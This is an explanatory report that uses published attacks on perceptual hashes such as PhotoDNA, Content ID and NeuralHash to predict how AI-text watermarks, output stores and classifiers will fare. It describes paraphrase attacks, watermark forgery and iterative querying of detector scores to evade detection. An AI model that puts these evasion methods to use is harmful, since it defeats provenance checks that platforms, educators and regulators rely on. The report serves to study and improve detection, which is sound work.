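# What attacks on perceptual hashing predict for AI-text watermarks and detectors

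## Background: how hashes, watermarks and classifiers recognise content

Perceptual hashing is a way to recognise copies of known images, sound recordings and videos even after someone has altered them. A program computes a short code, the perceptual hash, from each file so that files that look or sound alike get equal or close hashes. Platforms have used the technique since the 2000s, mainly against copyright infringement and images of child sexual abuse. Researchers have shown how to alter a picture so that its hash no longer matches, how to make unrelated pictures match, and how to reconstruct a rough version of a picture from its hash.

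Recognising machine-written text is a younger field with a similar difficulty. A detector has to recognise a machine-written text after someone has reworded it, without flagging what a person wrote unaided. Rewording a text to evade a detector, usually with another language model, is called a paraphrase attack. If paraphrasing changes text in the way editing changes images, past attacks on hashing are a fair guide to what text detectors will face. Whether it does depends on how the systems work, and there are four main kinds.

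### Four ways to recognise content

In hash matching, an organisation that holds the unwanted or protected items computes a hash of each and gives the hashes to a platform, which hashes every upload and looks for a match. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, point out that hashes are short and so quick to compare, and that the platform need not possess the items, which matters where possession is a crime.

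*Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, gives a toy example of how such a code is made. The program turns a photograph grey, shrinks it and divides it into a grid of five by five squares. It writes 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for the rest. The example photograph gives the 25-bit hash 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. Brightening the whole picture a little raises the brightness of every square and the average together, so the hash stays the same. Adding a small logo in one corner may change one bit. The program therefore counts the bits that differ between two hashes and accepts a match if this distance is within a set limit, the matching threshold.

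Text has a close relative of the hash list, which is a store of everything a model has written. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed that the provider of a language model keep each output and let outsiders check texts against the collection. Suppose that the store holds the sentence "The council voted on Tuesday to close the town's only library", and that someone submits "On Tuesday councillors decided to shut the one library in town". The two share few words. But a program can turn each text into a vector, a row of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the angle between the vectors:

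score = the largest value, over all stored texts *i*, of (**y′** · **y**ᵢ) / (|**y′**| |**y**ᵢ|)

**y′** is the submitted text and **y**ᵢ is a stored one. A verbatim copy scores 1. With one such program, random pairs of paragraphs from the same book averaged 0.09, and pairs of human paraphrases averaged 0.76. The provider picks a threshold and reports a match when the score exceeds it.

Detecting a text watermark does not require a list of known content. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is on average about three quarters of an English word), and at most steps several tokens would be acceptable. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes how the model slightly favours the acceptable tokens that a secret key singles out, without adding anything extra to the text. A detector with the same key then counts how often those tokens appear.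 Providers have had a reason to adopt such watermarks since 2 August 2026, when an EU duty to mark AI output took effect.

In the simplest "green-list" watermarks, the key favours half of the vocabulary at each step, so each token written without knowledge of the key is like a coin toss. A 200-token passage of such text will contain about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 or more is over four standard deviations above that and would occur by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 passages. In a 20-token passage, the same proportion, 13 or more, would occur by chance about one time in eight, so short texts are hard to judge. Computer code and brief factual answers are also hard to judge, because the model has so little choice of tokens that the key can hardly affect its output.

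An AI-text classifier uses only a text's style and statistics, without a list or a key, to judge whether it is machine-written. Developers train some classifiers on samples of human and machine writing. Others use a language model's own probabilities, as does DetectGPT, one of the programs that Krishna and colleagues tested. Given the sentence "The committee approved the budget after a short debate", DetectGPT makes many slight variants, such as "The panel passed the budget after a brief debate", and uses a language model to calculate how probable each version is. If the original is more probable than nearly all of its variants, a machine probably wrote it, since models tend to produce the wording to which they assign the highest probability.

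A hash list catches only near-copies of items already on it, whereas a trained classifier can recognise a new item of a familiar type, as Abelson and colleagues note for images. A store covers only one provider's outputs, and a watermark detector finds only watermarks made with one provider's key. Srinivasan (2024) points out in *Detecting AI fingerprints* that anyone who wants to know whether a text carries any watermark must therefore try every provider's detector, and that negative results from all of them still prove little. Using more detectors also increases the chance of a false positive. If twenty independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, about 18% of human texts will be flagged by at least one.

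### Tolerance and the matching threshold

Perceptual hashes share their name with cryptographic hashes, which have the opposite purpose. NIST, the US standards agency, specifies in its Secure Hash Standard that any change to a message will very probably change the code computed from it, and that finding two messages with the same code should be infeasible in practice. One of the standard's functions, SHA-256, turns "hello" into a code that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Matching codes are therefore excellent evidence that two files are identical, but they can't be used to find a photograph that someone has saved at lower quality.

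A perceptual hash has to tolerate that kind of change, which means that different pictures can also match. The 5-by-5 hash discards colour and any detail within a square, so two pictures that differ only in those respects get the same code. When the system treats two clearly different items as the same, the match is called a collision, or a natural collision if nobody engineered it. The threshold makes collisions more likely. There are about 33.6 million 25-bit codes, and each listed code matches 326 of them at a threshold of two bits and 2,626 at a threshold of three. If unrelated pictures were spread evenly over the codes, a list of 1,000 items would wrongly match about 1% of them at a threshold of two and about 7.5% at a threshold of three. Real hashes are longer, which makes false matches less likely, but real pictures are not spread evenly, and similar-looking ones such as photographs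 of faces have codes that cluster together.

No design can remove this difficulty entirely. Any picture can be turned into any other through a series of changes too small to notice. Somewhere in that series the code crosses the threshold, so two consecutive pictures that look the same to a person fall on different sides of it. Ofcom defines a perfect perceptual hash but says that none is known.

In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured the trade-off between false matches and missed matches in PhotoDNA, a widely used perceptual hash function whose design Microsoft keeps secret. They hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and compared every pair of hashes. At least 4,629 of the photographs were duplicates or near-duplicates that should match.

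| Matching threshold | Duplicates missed | Pairs of different images matched |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24.1% | 1 |
| 175 | 17.8% | 32 |

The looser setting found 294 more true matches and 31 more false ones. That looks like a good trade-off for a collection of this size, but false matches grow with the number of pairs, which grows with the square of the collection's size. No single setting is right for every use, because the harm done by a missed item or a false accusation depends on the context. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) leaves the setting to platforms, but adds that a platform that sets its matching to catch as much as possible will probably need to have people check a larger share of the matches.

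The trade-off also applies to strengthening a hash, because changes that make it harder to evade can also make it match unrelated images. In the extreme case, a matcher that accepts everything cannot be evaded but is useless. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which tests a method of hardening existing image hashes against evasion, therefore also measures how often unrelated images match. For most of the hashes, the rate stayed at or near zero. For one it rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, and another, in the configuration tested, matched unrelated images 100% of the time with or without the hardening. A high detection rate (the share of items that should be flagged and are) therefore means little without the false positive rate (the share of items that should not be flagged but are).

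The same trade-off applies to text detectors. Lowering the match threshold for a store of past outputs catches heavier paraphrases, but it also flags people who happened to write something similar. Detection can also fall as the store grows. When Krishna and colleagues enlarged theirs from one million outputs to 15 million and held the false positive rate at 1%, detection of paraphrased Wikipedia-style text fell from 90.0% to 80.4%, though it fell only from 98.3% to 97.3% for text in the style of older books. An advantage of watermarks is that the provider can calculate the false positive rate in advance, because unmarked text behaves like coin tosses whoever wrote it. The maker of a classifier has to estimate the rate from samples of human writing, which varies from person to person.

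### What attackers want and what they know

Attacks on all these systems have one of three aims. The most common is probably evasion, which means changing an item to avoid detection while keeping its appearance or meaning.

An attacker may instead want a false match. Against a hash list, the attacker constructs a second preimage, a different item whose hash matches that of a given item, so that a harmless picture triggers an alarm. Ofcom also describes someone altering an item before it enters the list so that it will later match an innocent picture. The equivalent attack on watermarks is forgery (or spoofing), which puts a provider's watermark on text that the provider's model did not write. In 2024, Srinivasan thought forgery would probably be rarer than evasion and was unsure how much it would matter. A store of past outputs seems open to a simpler attack, in which someone adds another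 person's text to the store by getting the model to repeat it.

Finally, an attacker may want to recover hidden information. A perceptual hash preserves some of what its picture looks like, and researchers have used hashes to reconstruct approximate originals. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel warn that a longer hash reveals more, so lengthening hashes to reduce collisions makes this problem worse. An attacker may also want to recover a watermark's key, or the rule by which the key favours words, or to extract other people's conversations with the model from a store.

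An attacker's chances depend on how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, they know its inner workings, either from a published design or from a copy of the detector they can examine. In a black-box attack, they see only its outputs. According to Ofcom, many of the published attacks on perceptual hashes need a copy of the hash function, or at least one hash from the list or the picture it was made from. Secrecy is therefore a defence, though it also keeps out researchers who might find faults. It is hard to maintain under client-side scanning, which checks files on the user's own device before they are encrypted or uploaded, because part of the detector is then on every device. Abelson and colleagues cite an old rule of cryptography that designers should assume "the enemy knows the system" and rely only on keeping the keys secret.

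Ordinary perceptual hashing cannot follow that rule because it has no key, so the function itself has to be secret. Watermark designers can follow it by publishing the method and keeping only the key secret.

Even without the key, an attacker may need only the detector's answers, submitting one rewording after another until one passes. A detector that returns a score makes this search easier than one that returns yes or no, because the score shows whether each change helped. Srinivasan suggests that charging for each query would limit this trial and error. An attacker can also paraphrase without consulting a detector. Krishna and colleagues did this in their main experiments, rewording each text once and using the result.

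### Base rates

Even without an attacker, a false positive rate that sounds small can produce many false accusations. Take 10,000 documents of which 5% are AI-written, and a detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 400 of the 500 AI-written documents. It also flags 95 of the 9,500 that people wrote. Of its 495 flags, 19% are wrong. The proportion changes a good deal with the assumptions:

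| AI-written share | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 5% | 80% | 0.1% | 400 | about 10 | 2% |

In the third row, AI users have learned to evade detection, for example by paraphrasing, and the detection rate has dropped to 20%. Just as many innocent writers are flagged as before, but they now make up about half of everyone accused. Evasion therefore makes the remaining flags less reliable, in addition to letting more AI users go undetected.

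A detection rate is meaningful only at a stated false positive rate. Researchers working on text often set the false positive rate at 1%, which Krishna and colleagues themselves say is likely too high in practice. Srinivasan agrees, referring to spam filtering and education.

### Is paraphrasing to text what editing is to images?

Perceptual hashing most closely resembles AI-text detection that checks a text against a store of past outputs. Both methods measure an item's distance from known items, and an attacker tries to move the item beyond the matching threshold without spoiling it. The comparison is weaker in other respects, including how much of the original survives the change. Perceptual hashing compares pictures, not the things in them. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers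 may. A cropped or compressed photograph is still largely the same picture, but a thorough paraphrase may keep hardly any of the original words. That makes it more like a second, very different photograph of the same hamburger, which perceptual hashes were not designed to match.

A text detector can try to follow the meaning instead of the words, but people can independently write sentences with the same meaning, as when a hundred students answer the same exam question. Image matching seldom has this problem, because two strangers rarely take the same photograph by accident. Text also has less room to hide a mark. In a text, as Srinivasan puts it, "what you read is all there is", whereas an image contains detail that no viewer notices.

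It is also less clear what a text detector should find. A photograph either is or is not a copy of a listed one, but a text may be a person's draft that a model has tidied up. Nemecek and colleagues observe that watermark designers calculate the false positive rate for text with no watermark, and that there are few published error rates for such mixed cases.

Watermarking text has some advantages over hashing images. The provider of a language model controls the text as it is generated, and can change the key for whatever the model generates next. The keeper of a hash list has no control over how the pictures are made, and cannot move to a better hash function without the original files, which may be illegal to keep. But evaders have more freedom to change text. Someone who shares a particular picture can alter it only so far before it stops being the picture they want, while someone who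 wants an essay can usually change every sentence as long as it makes the same points.

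## Content ID and the Christchurch video: matching altered copies

YouTube launched Content ID in 2007 to find copyrighted music and video in users' uploads. Participating copyright owners give YouTube a reference file of each work. YouTube computes a perceptual hash of the file, which it calls a "fingerprint", and automatically places a claim on any upload that matches. The owner chooses in advance whether YouTube blocks claimed videos, tracks their viewing figures, or runs advertisements on them and passes revenue to the owner.

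Owners chose to take the revenue for over 90% of claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, a summary of YouTube's latest copyright transparency report. By the end of 2024 they had received more than $12 billion. This arrangement probably discourages evasion, because an uploader who never expected to earn anything loses little when a video matches. Text detection has no equivalent, because a student whose essay is flagged has no revenue to give up.

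### How a sound recording gets a fingerprint

YouTube keeps the details of Content ID secret. *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2019) describes a published method from the makers of Shazam, an app that names a song from a short recording. The method starts with a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment, and keeps only the positions of the peaks. If a singer holds the A above middle C twelve seconds into a song, the chart has a peak at 440 hertz and twelve seconds. Background hiss adds a little strength at every frequency but usually does not move the peak. Each part of the fingerprint depends on only a short stretch of sound, so the program can recognise a clip from anywhere in the song.

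Other changes do move the peaks. Raising the song by a semitone shifts the peak at 440 hertz to 466. Playing it 6% faster has the same effect and also brings the peaks closer together in time. A listener still recognizes the song, but a program that searches for the peaks in their original positions will miss it unless its designers allowed for these shifts.

### Evasion by ordinary users

YouTube reports that uploaders shift the pitch of the audio, mirror the picture, put a frame around it, and change its colours or proportions. These edits take little skill. In Ofcom's toy example, mirroring the photograph changes four of the 25 bits in its hash, enough to avoid a match when the threshold is two or three bits.

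A platform could respond by also storing a mirrored version of every reference item, but that would double the list and roughly double the chance that an unrelated picture matches something on it. YouTube acknowledges the general problem, writing that Content ID must keep adapting to altered copies but "cannot extrapolate so far" that it catches works that are merely similar.

YouTube also lets many copyright owners claim videos that Content ID missed. In the second half of 2023, they made 3.7 million claims by hand, compared with just over a billion automatic ones. Uploaders disputed 0.97% of the manual claims and 0.42% of the automatic ones, so people weren't obviously better judges than the program, though they may have had harder cases. The number of manual claims doesn't measure how much evasion succeeds, because some of the misses were brief extracts that nobody had tried to hide, and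 owners don't find every copy.

### Adversarial audio

An attacker can calculate which small change to a recording will most damage its fingerprint, rather than trying alterations by ear. Saadatpanah and colleagues built a small neural network that imitates the Shazam method. They used it to work out how each change to the sound wave would affect the peaks used in the fingerprint, and adjusted the wave step by step. In this white-box setting, they removed 99% of the fingerprint with changes they judged listeners would not notice.

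They then tried to evade Content ID and AudioTag, a free music-recognition service, without knowing how either worked internally. They computed the changes on their own network and hoped the same changes would fool both services. Changes that moved each peak only slightly were unlikely to do this, so they required the peaks to move further for this test. They also made a "remix" version, which pushed the fingerprint towards that of another piece of music and sounded more natural.

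The test used a 30-second clip from each of two songs, Stevie Wonder's "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" and Kesha's "Tik Tok". The table gives the largest change to any point of the sound wave in the versions that escaped detection, on a scale where the recording's values run from 0 to 1.

| System | Computed change | Remix version | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioTag | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Content ID | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

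Random noise had to be three to four times as strong as the computed changes to work, so the calculation helped. The alteration needed for AudioTag was hard to hear. Content ID required one about three times as large, which was quite noticeable, although the songs were still recognisable. A pirate might not prefer the result to an ordinary pitch shift.

The experiment showed that it was possible to evade Content ID in 2019. Two clips are too few to estimate a success rate, and the result reveals little about how Content ID works or whether someone with a copy of it could evade it with inaudible changes. The researchers noted that they were not audio specialists and expected better tools to produce stronger attacks. YouTube may have changed the system since then.

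They had a more general reason to think copyright matching was vulnerable. A song-naming app can safely guess when it is unsure, but a copyright matcher can't, because nearly all uploads are lawful and a wrong guess may block one of them. Its operators must therefore require a closer match before flagging an upload, which makes evasion easier. Operators of AI-text detectors face the same pressure wherever most of the writing they check is human.

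### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. According to Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019), the company removed the original video and hashed it to detect and remove visually similar copies automatically. In the first 24 hours it removed about 1.5 million copies, blocking more than 1.2 million of them at upload. Rosen's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019) confirmed that the company removed the other 300,000 or so only after they had appeared on the site.

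Facebook therefore stopped about 80% of the copies it knew about before anyone could see them. The true detection rate at upload must have been lower, since Facebook could not count copies it had not found. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* documents copies that were still on Facebook a year later.

The company counted more than 800 visually distinct variants. Good Morning America quoted Rosen as saying that people had filmed television broadcasts, captured the video from websites and pointed their phones at computer screens. Some uploaders were probably trying to get past the filter, but many of these methods are just how people copy a video they can't download. Filming a screen tilts and crops the picture, adds glare and a border, and lowers the quality. A hash may still match after any one of these changes but fail when they are combined.

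There were so many uploaders that none of them needed to understand the hash. If each of 1.5 million uploads had a 1% chance of getting through, about 15,000 would. That many missed copies of a song would mean a small loss of revenue for a music company, but it is a serious failure when a platform wants nobody to see the video.

Facebook added audio matching to catch screen recordings, presumably because filming a screen degrades the picture more than the sound. It also shared the 800 or more variants with other companies through a common database so that each could look for them. Sharing them was worthwhile because people mostly passed on copies that someone else had made. The 1.5 million copies averaged about 1,900 per variant, and a platform that had listed a variant could block its other copies.

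Paraphrased text is less likely to repeat this way, because a language model can produce new wording for each request and a student hands in an essay only once. Adding a detected paraphrase to a store of past outputs would therefore help catch few other paraphrases. This method, which helped Facebook recover from hundreds of unskilled edits, would be most useful against text that many people copy, such as spam or propaganda.

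### False claims

Content ID was also used for a fraud that didn't require deceiving the matching program. In his *Plea Agreement* (2022) with the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, Webster Batista Fernandez admitted his part in the scheme. In 2016 he noticed that nobody was collecting money for many of the songs on the internet, and he began uploading such songs and claiming them as his own. The next year he and Jose Teran set up a company, MediaMuv, and told YouTube that it owned more than 50,000 songs. They paid helpers to find Latin music that no one had yet monetised, uploaded the recordings through YouTube's rights-management system under invented record labels, and collected the royalties. When they needed evidence of ownership, they forged contracts with artists' managers.

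The scheme brought in about $23.4 million. Teran was sentenced to 70 months (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties*, 2023). TorrentFreak's *'Lead' YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* reports that Batista received 46 months and that MediaMuv had gained access to Content ID through a trusted third-party company.

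Every match in this scheme could have been technically correct, because the reference file and the videos that matched it all contained the song. The false information was the owner's name, which no fingerprint can check because the sound of a recording doesn't identify its legal owner. A better hash would have made the fraud more profitable by finding more copies. A database of AI outputs would fail in the same way if someone added another person's writing to it.

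### How often claims are wrong

YouTube handled 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes. Those who lost and then appealed won 75% of their appeals. The first round of disputes alone overturned about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total.

This percentage is a poor estimate of the error rate. Some valid claims lapse because the claimant does not reply in time. A larger problem is that many uploaders with a good case may never dispute, because they fear a penalty or because the video stays online anyway. A low dispute rate could therefore mean that the system is accurate or that people find it too risky or tiresome to challenge.

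Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune*, tested the system by privately uploading several thousand videos. Content ID flagged 45% of those it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. These rates apply to the researchers' own selection of videos, so they don't mean that 45% of all claims on YouTube are wrong, but they suggest that disputes reveal only part of the problem. The researchers considered the matching technology advanced and blamed the errors mainly on the rules about who may use it. They attributed the wrongful flags to "copyright trolls", people who claim works they have no right to, and found that the system served major record labels better than independent ones.

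### Disputes and access to claiming tools

YouTube passes a dispute to the claimant rather than deciding who owns the work. The claimant has 30 days to release the claim or uphold it. If the claimant upholds it, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant must then release the claim or file a legal request to remove the video. If that request succeeds, the uploader's channel receives a copyright strike, and three strikes can close the channel. The uploader can answer with a legal counter-notice, after which YouTube restores the video unless the claimant goes to court. Only 10,698 claims reached this stage in 2025, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

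In most cases, the claimant is the first to judge a dispute over its own claim, and the uploader has to risk a strike to appeal. The high success rate on appeal suggests that appealing is worthwhile, but it probably also reflects who appeals, since people with weak cases have more reason to stop.

YouTube's other main safeguard is to limit who can make automatic claims. In 2025 only 7,626 organisations had access to Content ID, and 4,454 used it. Anyone can ask YouTube to remove a video through a web form, and 295,531 rightsholders did so. YouTube's reviewers thought more than 6% of the requests through the form were probably false claims of ownership. The rate of attempted abuse was over ten times higher through the form than through the other tools combined.

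Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which Media Nov Records, a company that posts AI-generated videos to YouTube in bulk, falsely claimed Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube removed the video, gave her channel a strike and rejected both of her appeals. Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of a journalist's email. The strike suggests that this was a removal request and not a Content ID claim, so restricting Content ID would not have helped her.

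Limiting access makes it harder for small labels and independent musicians to protect their work. It also failed to keep out MediaMuv, which had to convince only one approved intermediary. Even so, the difference in abuse rates is a fairly strong argument for checking claimants before giving them powerful tools.

### The EU ruling on upload filters

European law made the treatment of lawful uploads a legal matter as well as a question of company policy. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for their users' infringements unless they make "best efforts" to obtain licences and to keep out works that owners have identified to them. Dergacheva (2023), in *Mandate to overblock*, writes that thousands of people marched against the directive in spring 2019, and that critics expected it to force platforms to filter uploads automatically. Poland asked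 the EU Court of Justice to annul the filtering provisions.

In April 2022, in case C-401/19, the court upheld them with conditions. It agreed that platforms with very large numbers of uploads would in practice have to use automatic recognition tools, and that this restricted freedom of expression. The restriction was acceptable only with adequate safeguards. A filter that might block lawful uploads because it could not adequately distinguish them from unlawful ones would be incompatible with that freedom. The law also could not require a platform to block material if the platform would have to make its own legal assessment to know that the material was unlawful.

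A perceptual hash is poorly suited to separating lawful uses from unlawful ones. A parody may lawfully contain an extract from a film, and the hash would still be correct to match it. Improving the hash doesn't help, because whether the use is lawful depends on what the uploader has done with the extract. A perfectly accurate AI-text detector would have a similar limit at a university that allows some uses of AI, since it could establish that a model wrote a passage but not that the student had broken a rule.

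The directive also requires platforms to offer a complaints procedure in which people review decisions to block or remove uploads. The court treated this procedure as an additional protection, so a platform cannot block lawful uploads freely and rely on uploaders to complain.

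## PhotoDNA: a secret hash function and its published attacks

Sharing an image of child sexual abuse is illegal in almost any setting, whereas a film extract may be lawful in a parody. How an uploader is using the material therefore matters less when a system checks for abuse images than when it checks for copyrighted film. False matches are more serious, though, because they can lead to a closed account or a police report instead of a lost advertising payment.

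The most widely used function for this purpose is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid. The year before, they had agreed on requirements with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of such images in the United States. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote these requirements, under which the function had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, classify at least 99% of child pornography correctly, and wrongly classify an image as child pornography at most once in 50 billion. It was also not allowed to extract or share any identifiable part of a picture.

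By 2023 more than 150 organisations used PhotoDNA, including NCMEC, Facebook, Reddit and Discord. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 of them as abuse material, or about one in 370,000.

A PhotoDNA hash is a row of 144 numbers, each between 0 and 255, which makes 1,152 bits. Microsoft has not said how it compares two hashes or what threshold it applies. Researchers usually calculate

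distance = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₁₄₄ − y₁₄₄)²)

where *x* and *y* are the two hashes. If every number differs by 12.5, the distance is 12.5 × √144 = 150. Martin Steinebach, who analysed the function in 2023, recommended a threshold between 150 and 175. He reported that this range produced no false matches and caught more than 99% of true copies.

### Why Microsoft kept the function secret

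According to *Squint Hard Enough*, by Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, a company must sign a non-disclosure agreement to obtain PhotoDNA. The terms of Microsoft's online version also restrict access to the algorithm, the hash lists and the scan results. Neither Microsoft nor NCMEC has explained the policy, but Prokos and colleagues assume both feared that public analysis would make the system less effective.

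The fear was reasonable, since anyone with a copy of the function can study how it responds to altered pictures. Facebook nevertheless published the full design of its own image hash, PDQ, in 2019. The specification warns users not to expect PDQ to resist deliberate attacks.

Secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to check PhotoDNA's accuracy. Even *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* covers only how the function performs in normal use, not attacks.

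### The leak and the first attacks

In 2021 someone leaked a compiled program that computes PhotoDNA hashes. According to Athalye's *Inverting PhotoDNA*, this happened around the time researchers found collisions in NeuralHash, the function Apple planned to use to scan photos on its customers' phones. Compiled code doesn't readily reveal how it computes a hash, so PhotoDNA was still a black box, but researchers could now query it with any picture, in private, as often as they liked.

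Athalye used the leak to test Microsoft's privacy claim that nobody could turn a PhotoDNA hash back into a picture. A 2019 study made with Microsoft's help had also concluded that machine learning could not classify pictures from their hashes. Athalye trained a neural network on pictures paired with their hashes to produce a picture from a hash alone. Its output was about as detailed as a thumbnail and showed the rough shapes of bodies and faces.

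The network supplied some of that detail itself. PhotoDNA discards colour, yet the reconstructions were in colour. A network trained only on celebrities' faces tended to produce faces whatever the original showed, so a recognisable face in a reconstruction is weak evidence of who was in the picture. Athalye also chose most of the published examples for their quality, though he added five random ones. Even so, the experiment disproved the claim that a hash reveals nothing useful, so a list of hashes is sensitive. Prokos and colleagues warn that a leaked list could harm the victims shown in the original pictures, even if an attacker could recover only a few simple facts about each one.

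Prokos and colleagues tried to create false matches using 30 random pairs of pictures from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They altered one picture in each pair to try to make PhotoDNA match it to the other. The attack needs the target picture's hash but not the picture itself. They succeeded with 17 of the 30 pairs, and tuned versions of the attack succeeded in up to 90% of runs. Against PDQ they succeeded with all 30, but had to change the pictures more. They also produced altered pictures that looked the same as the originals but no longer matched them. They reported the results to Microsoft and Facebook and did not publish their attack code.

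Whether an attack succeeded depended on the threshold, which they had to choose themselves. They compared every pair among 157 different pictures and set the threshold just below the smallest distance they found. Those roughly 12,000 pairs are enough to show that false matches are not common, but far too few to detect a rate of one in millions.

### The mathematical description of 2026

The remaining secrecy ended in March 2026, when Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel published *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*. The paper contains the first mathematical description of a function they call "Alleged PhotoDNA". They can't prove that Microsoft's code takes the same steps, but the two functions gave identical hashes for a large database of test images.

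The description makes attacks much easier because the function consists of simple arithmetic. An attacker who has the formula can calculate the effect of each change instead of estimating it by trial, as a black box would require. The researchers who attacked music matching did much the same with their imitation of Shazam's method. Deryck and colleagues produced false matches, altered pictures so that they escaped detection, and recovered rough shapes from hashes. Their attacks succeeded in all or nearly all cases and took seconds or minutes on a laptop, whereas earlier attacks had needed hours on parallel machines.

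Many of their false matches were also exact, with all 144 numbers the same, and the pictures still looked good. Prokos and colleagues had reached exact matches only by adding heavy visible noise. An exact match is worse for the defender because no stricter threshold can exclude it.

According to the security news site CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks work against the version of PhotoDNA now in use. Replacing the function would be slow. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists as one weakness of hash matching that operators may be unable to move a list from one function to another, because moving it requires the original files.

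Hardening the existing hashes is not a simple alternative. *Double Down on Defense* tests a method that slightly alters a picture before its owner publishes it, so that later copies are harder to disguise. This may suit a photographer or a news agency, but it can't protect a list of abuse images already in circulation.

### False matches without an attacker

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured how often PhotoDNA matches two different photographs that nobody has manipulated. They ran the leaked program in the test on celebrities' faces described earlier, and it produced one false match at a threshold of 150 and 32 at 175. At 150, it also missed 24.1% of the duplicates.

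These results contradict Steinebach's on both counts. He found no false matches below a distance of 200, but the closest pair of different faces here was 144 apart. The type of picture seems to explain much of the disagreement, because Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also hashed an equally large set of pictures without people and found no false matches.

The function probably misses fewer than 24.1% of true copies, because the researchers counted as duplicates identical files, filtered copies, and separate photographs of a person in almost the same pose. A program that looks for copies has no strong reason to match separate photographs. How much lower the rate is for true copies depends on the mix of duplicates, but 24.1% is far above the 1% that the designers allowed.

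They ran the same test on NeuralHash, whose hashes have 96 bits. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the collection's size, an ideal 96-bit hash should produce its first exact collision, with all 96 bits the same, after about 2⁴⁸ pictures, or 280 trillion. Among the celebrity faces, the first exact collision came after about 2¹⁶ pictures, or some 70,000, and the full set contained 12. When the researchers blurred the faces heavily, removing the details that distinguish them, the first came after about 3,000 pictures and the total rose to 270.

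The reason is that faces resemble one another. In an ideal hash, each bit is 1 for half of all pictures and no bit helps to predict another. If a bit is 1 with probability *p*, two pictures agree on it with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.5 for an ideal bit but 0.68 for a bit that is 1 for 80% of pictures. Of the 96 bits, 30 were 1 for less than 35% or more than 65% of the faces, while none fell outside that range for pictures without people.

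Uneven bits alone would reduce the number of pictures needed for a first collision only to about 2⁴³·⁵. Most of the remaining gap must come from bits that vary together. If two features of a face usually occur together, recording both adds little information. For faces, about 14% of bit pairs were clearly related, compared with 0.2% for pictures without people.

Apple reproduced all the NeuralHash results and acknowledged the problem. The computer-vision company Roboflow had already searched 1.43 million ImageNet pictures in 2021 and published naturally occurring NeuralHash collisions, although Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe theirs as the first. Their newer study adds to this by showing how much more often natural collisions occur among faces.

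A similar difference probably exists for text, since answers to the same exam question resemble one another much as faces do. A false positive rate measured on varied text would then be lower than the rate in a classroom.

### Effective hash length

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated an effective length for each hash to estimate how often false matches would occur in larger collections. The effective length is the number of bits an ideal hash would need to produce false matches as often as the real one.

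After the researchers set aside the duplicates, 197,970 pictures remained. The calculation for PhotoDNA at a threshold of 150 runs as follows:

number of pairs = 197,970 × 197,969 / 2 ≈ 19.6 billion

false matches = 1

chance per pair ≈ 1 / 19.6 billion ≈ 1 / 2³⁴·²

An ideal hash of *n* bits matches two unrelated pictures with probability 1/2ⁿ. By that measure, PhotoDNA's 1,152 bits behave like 34.2 ideal bits on these pictures. At a threshold of 175, the 32 false matches give a false-match probability of one in 612 million per pair, equivalent to 29.2 ideal bits.

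Tolerating edits causes part of this loss, because each hash on a list also matches an enormous number of neighbouring hashes. The effective length measures how well the hash can still distinguish pictures.

In a pool of *N* pictures, each one has *N* − 1 chances to match another. The share of pictures that match at least one other is

share = 1 − (1 − 1/2ⁿ)^(N − 1)

When the share is small, it is close to *N*/2ⁿ. With 100 million pictures and an effective length of 34.2 bits, it is about 0.5%, or roughly 500,000 pictures. With one million pictures, it is 0.005%. At a threshold of 175, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel put the share for 100 million pictures at 16.1%, although their formula gives about 15%.

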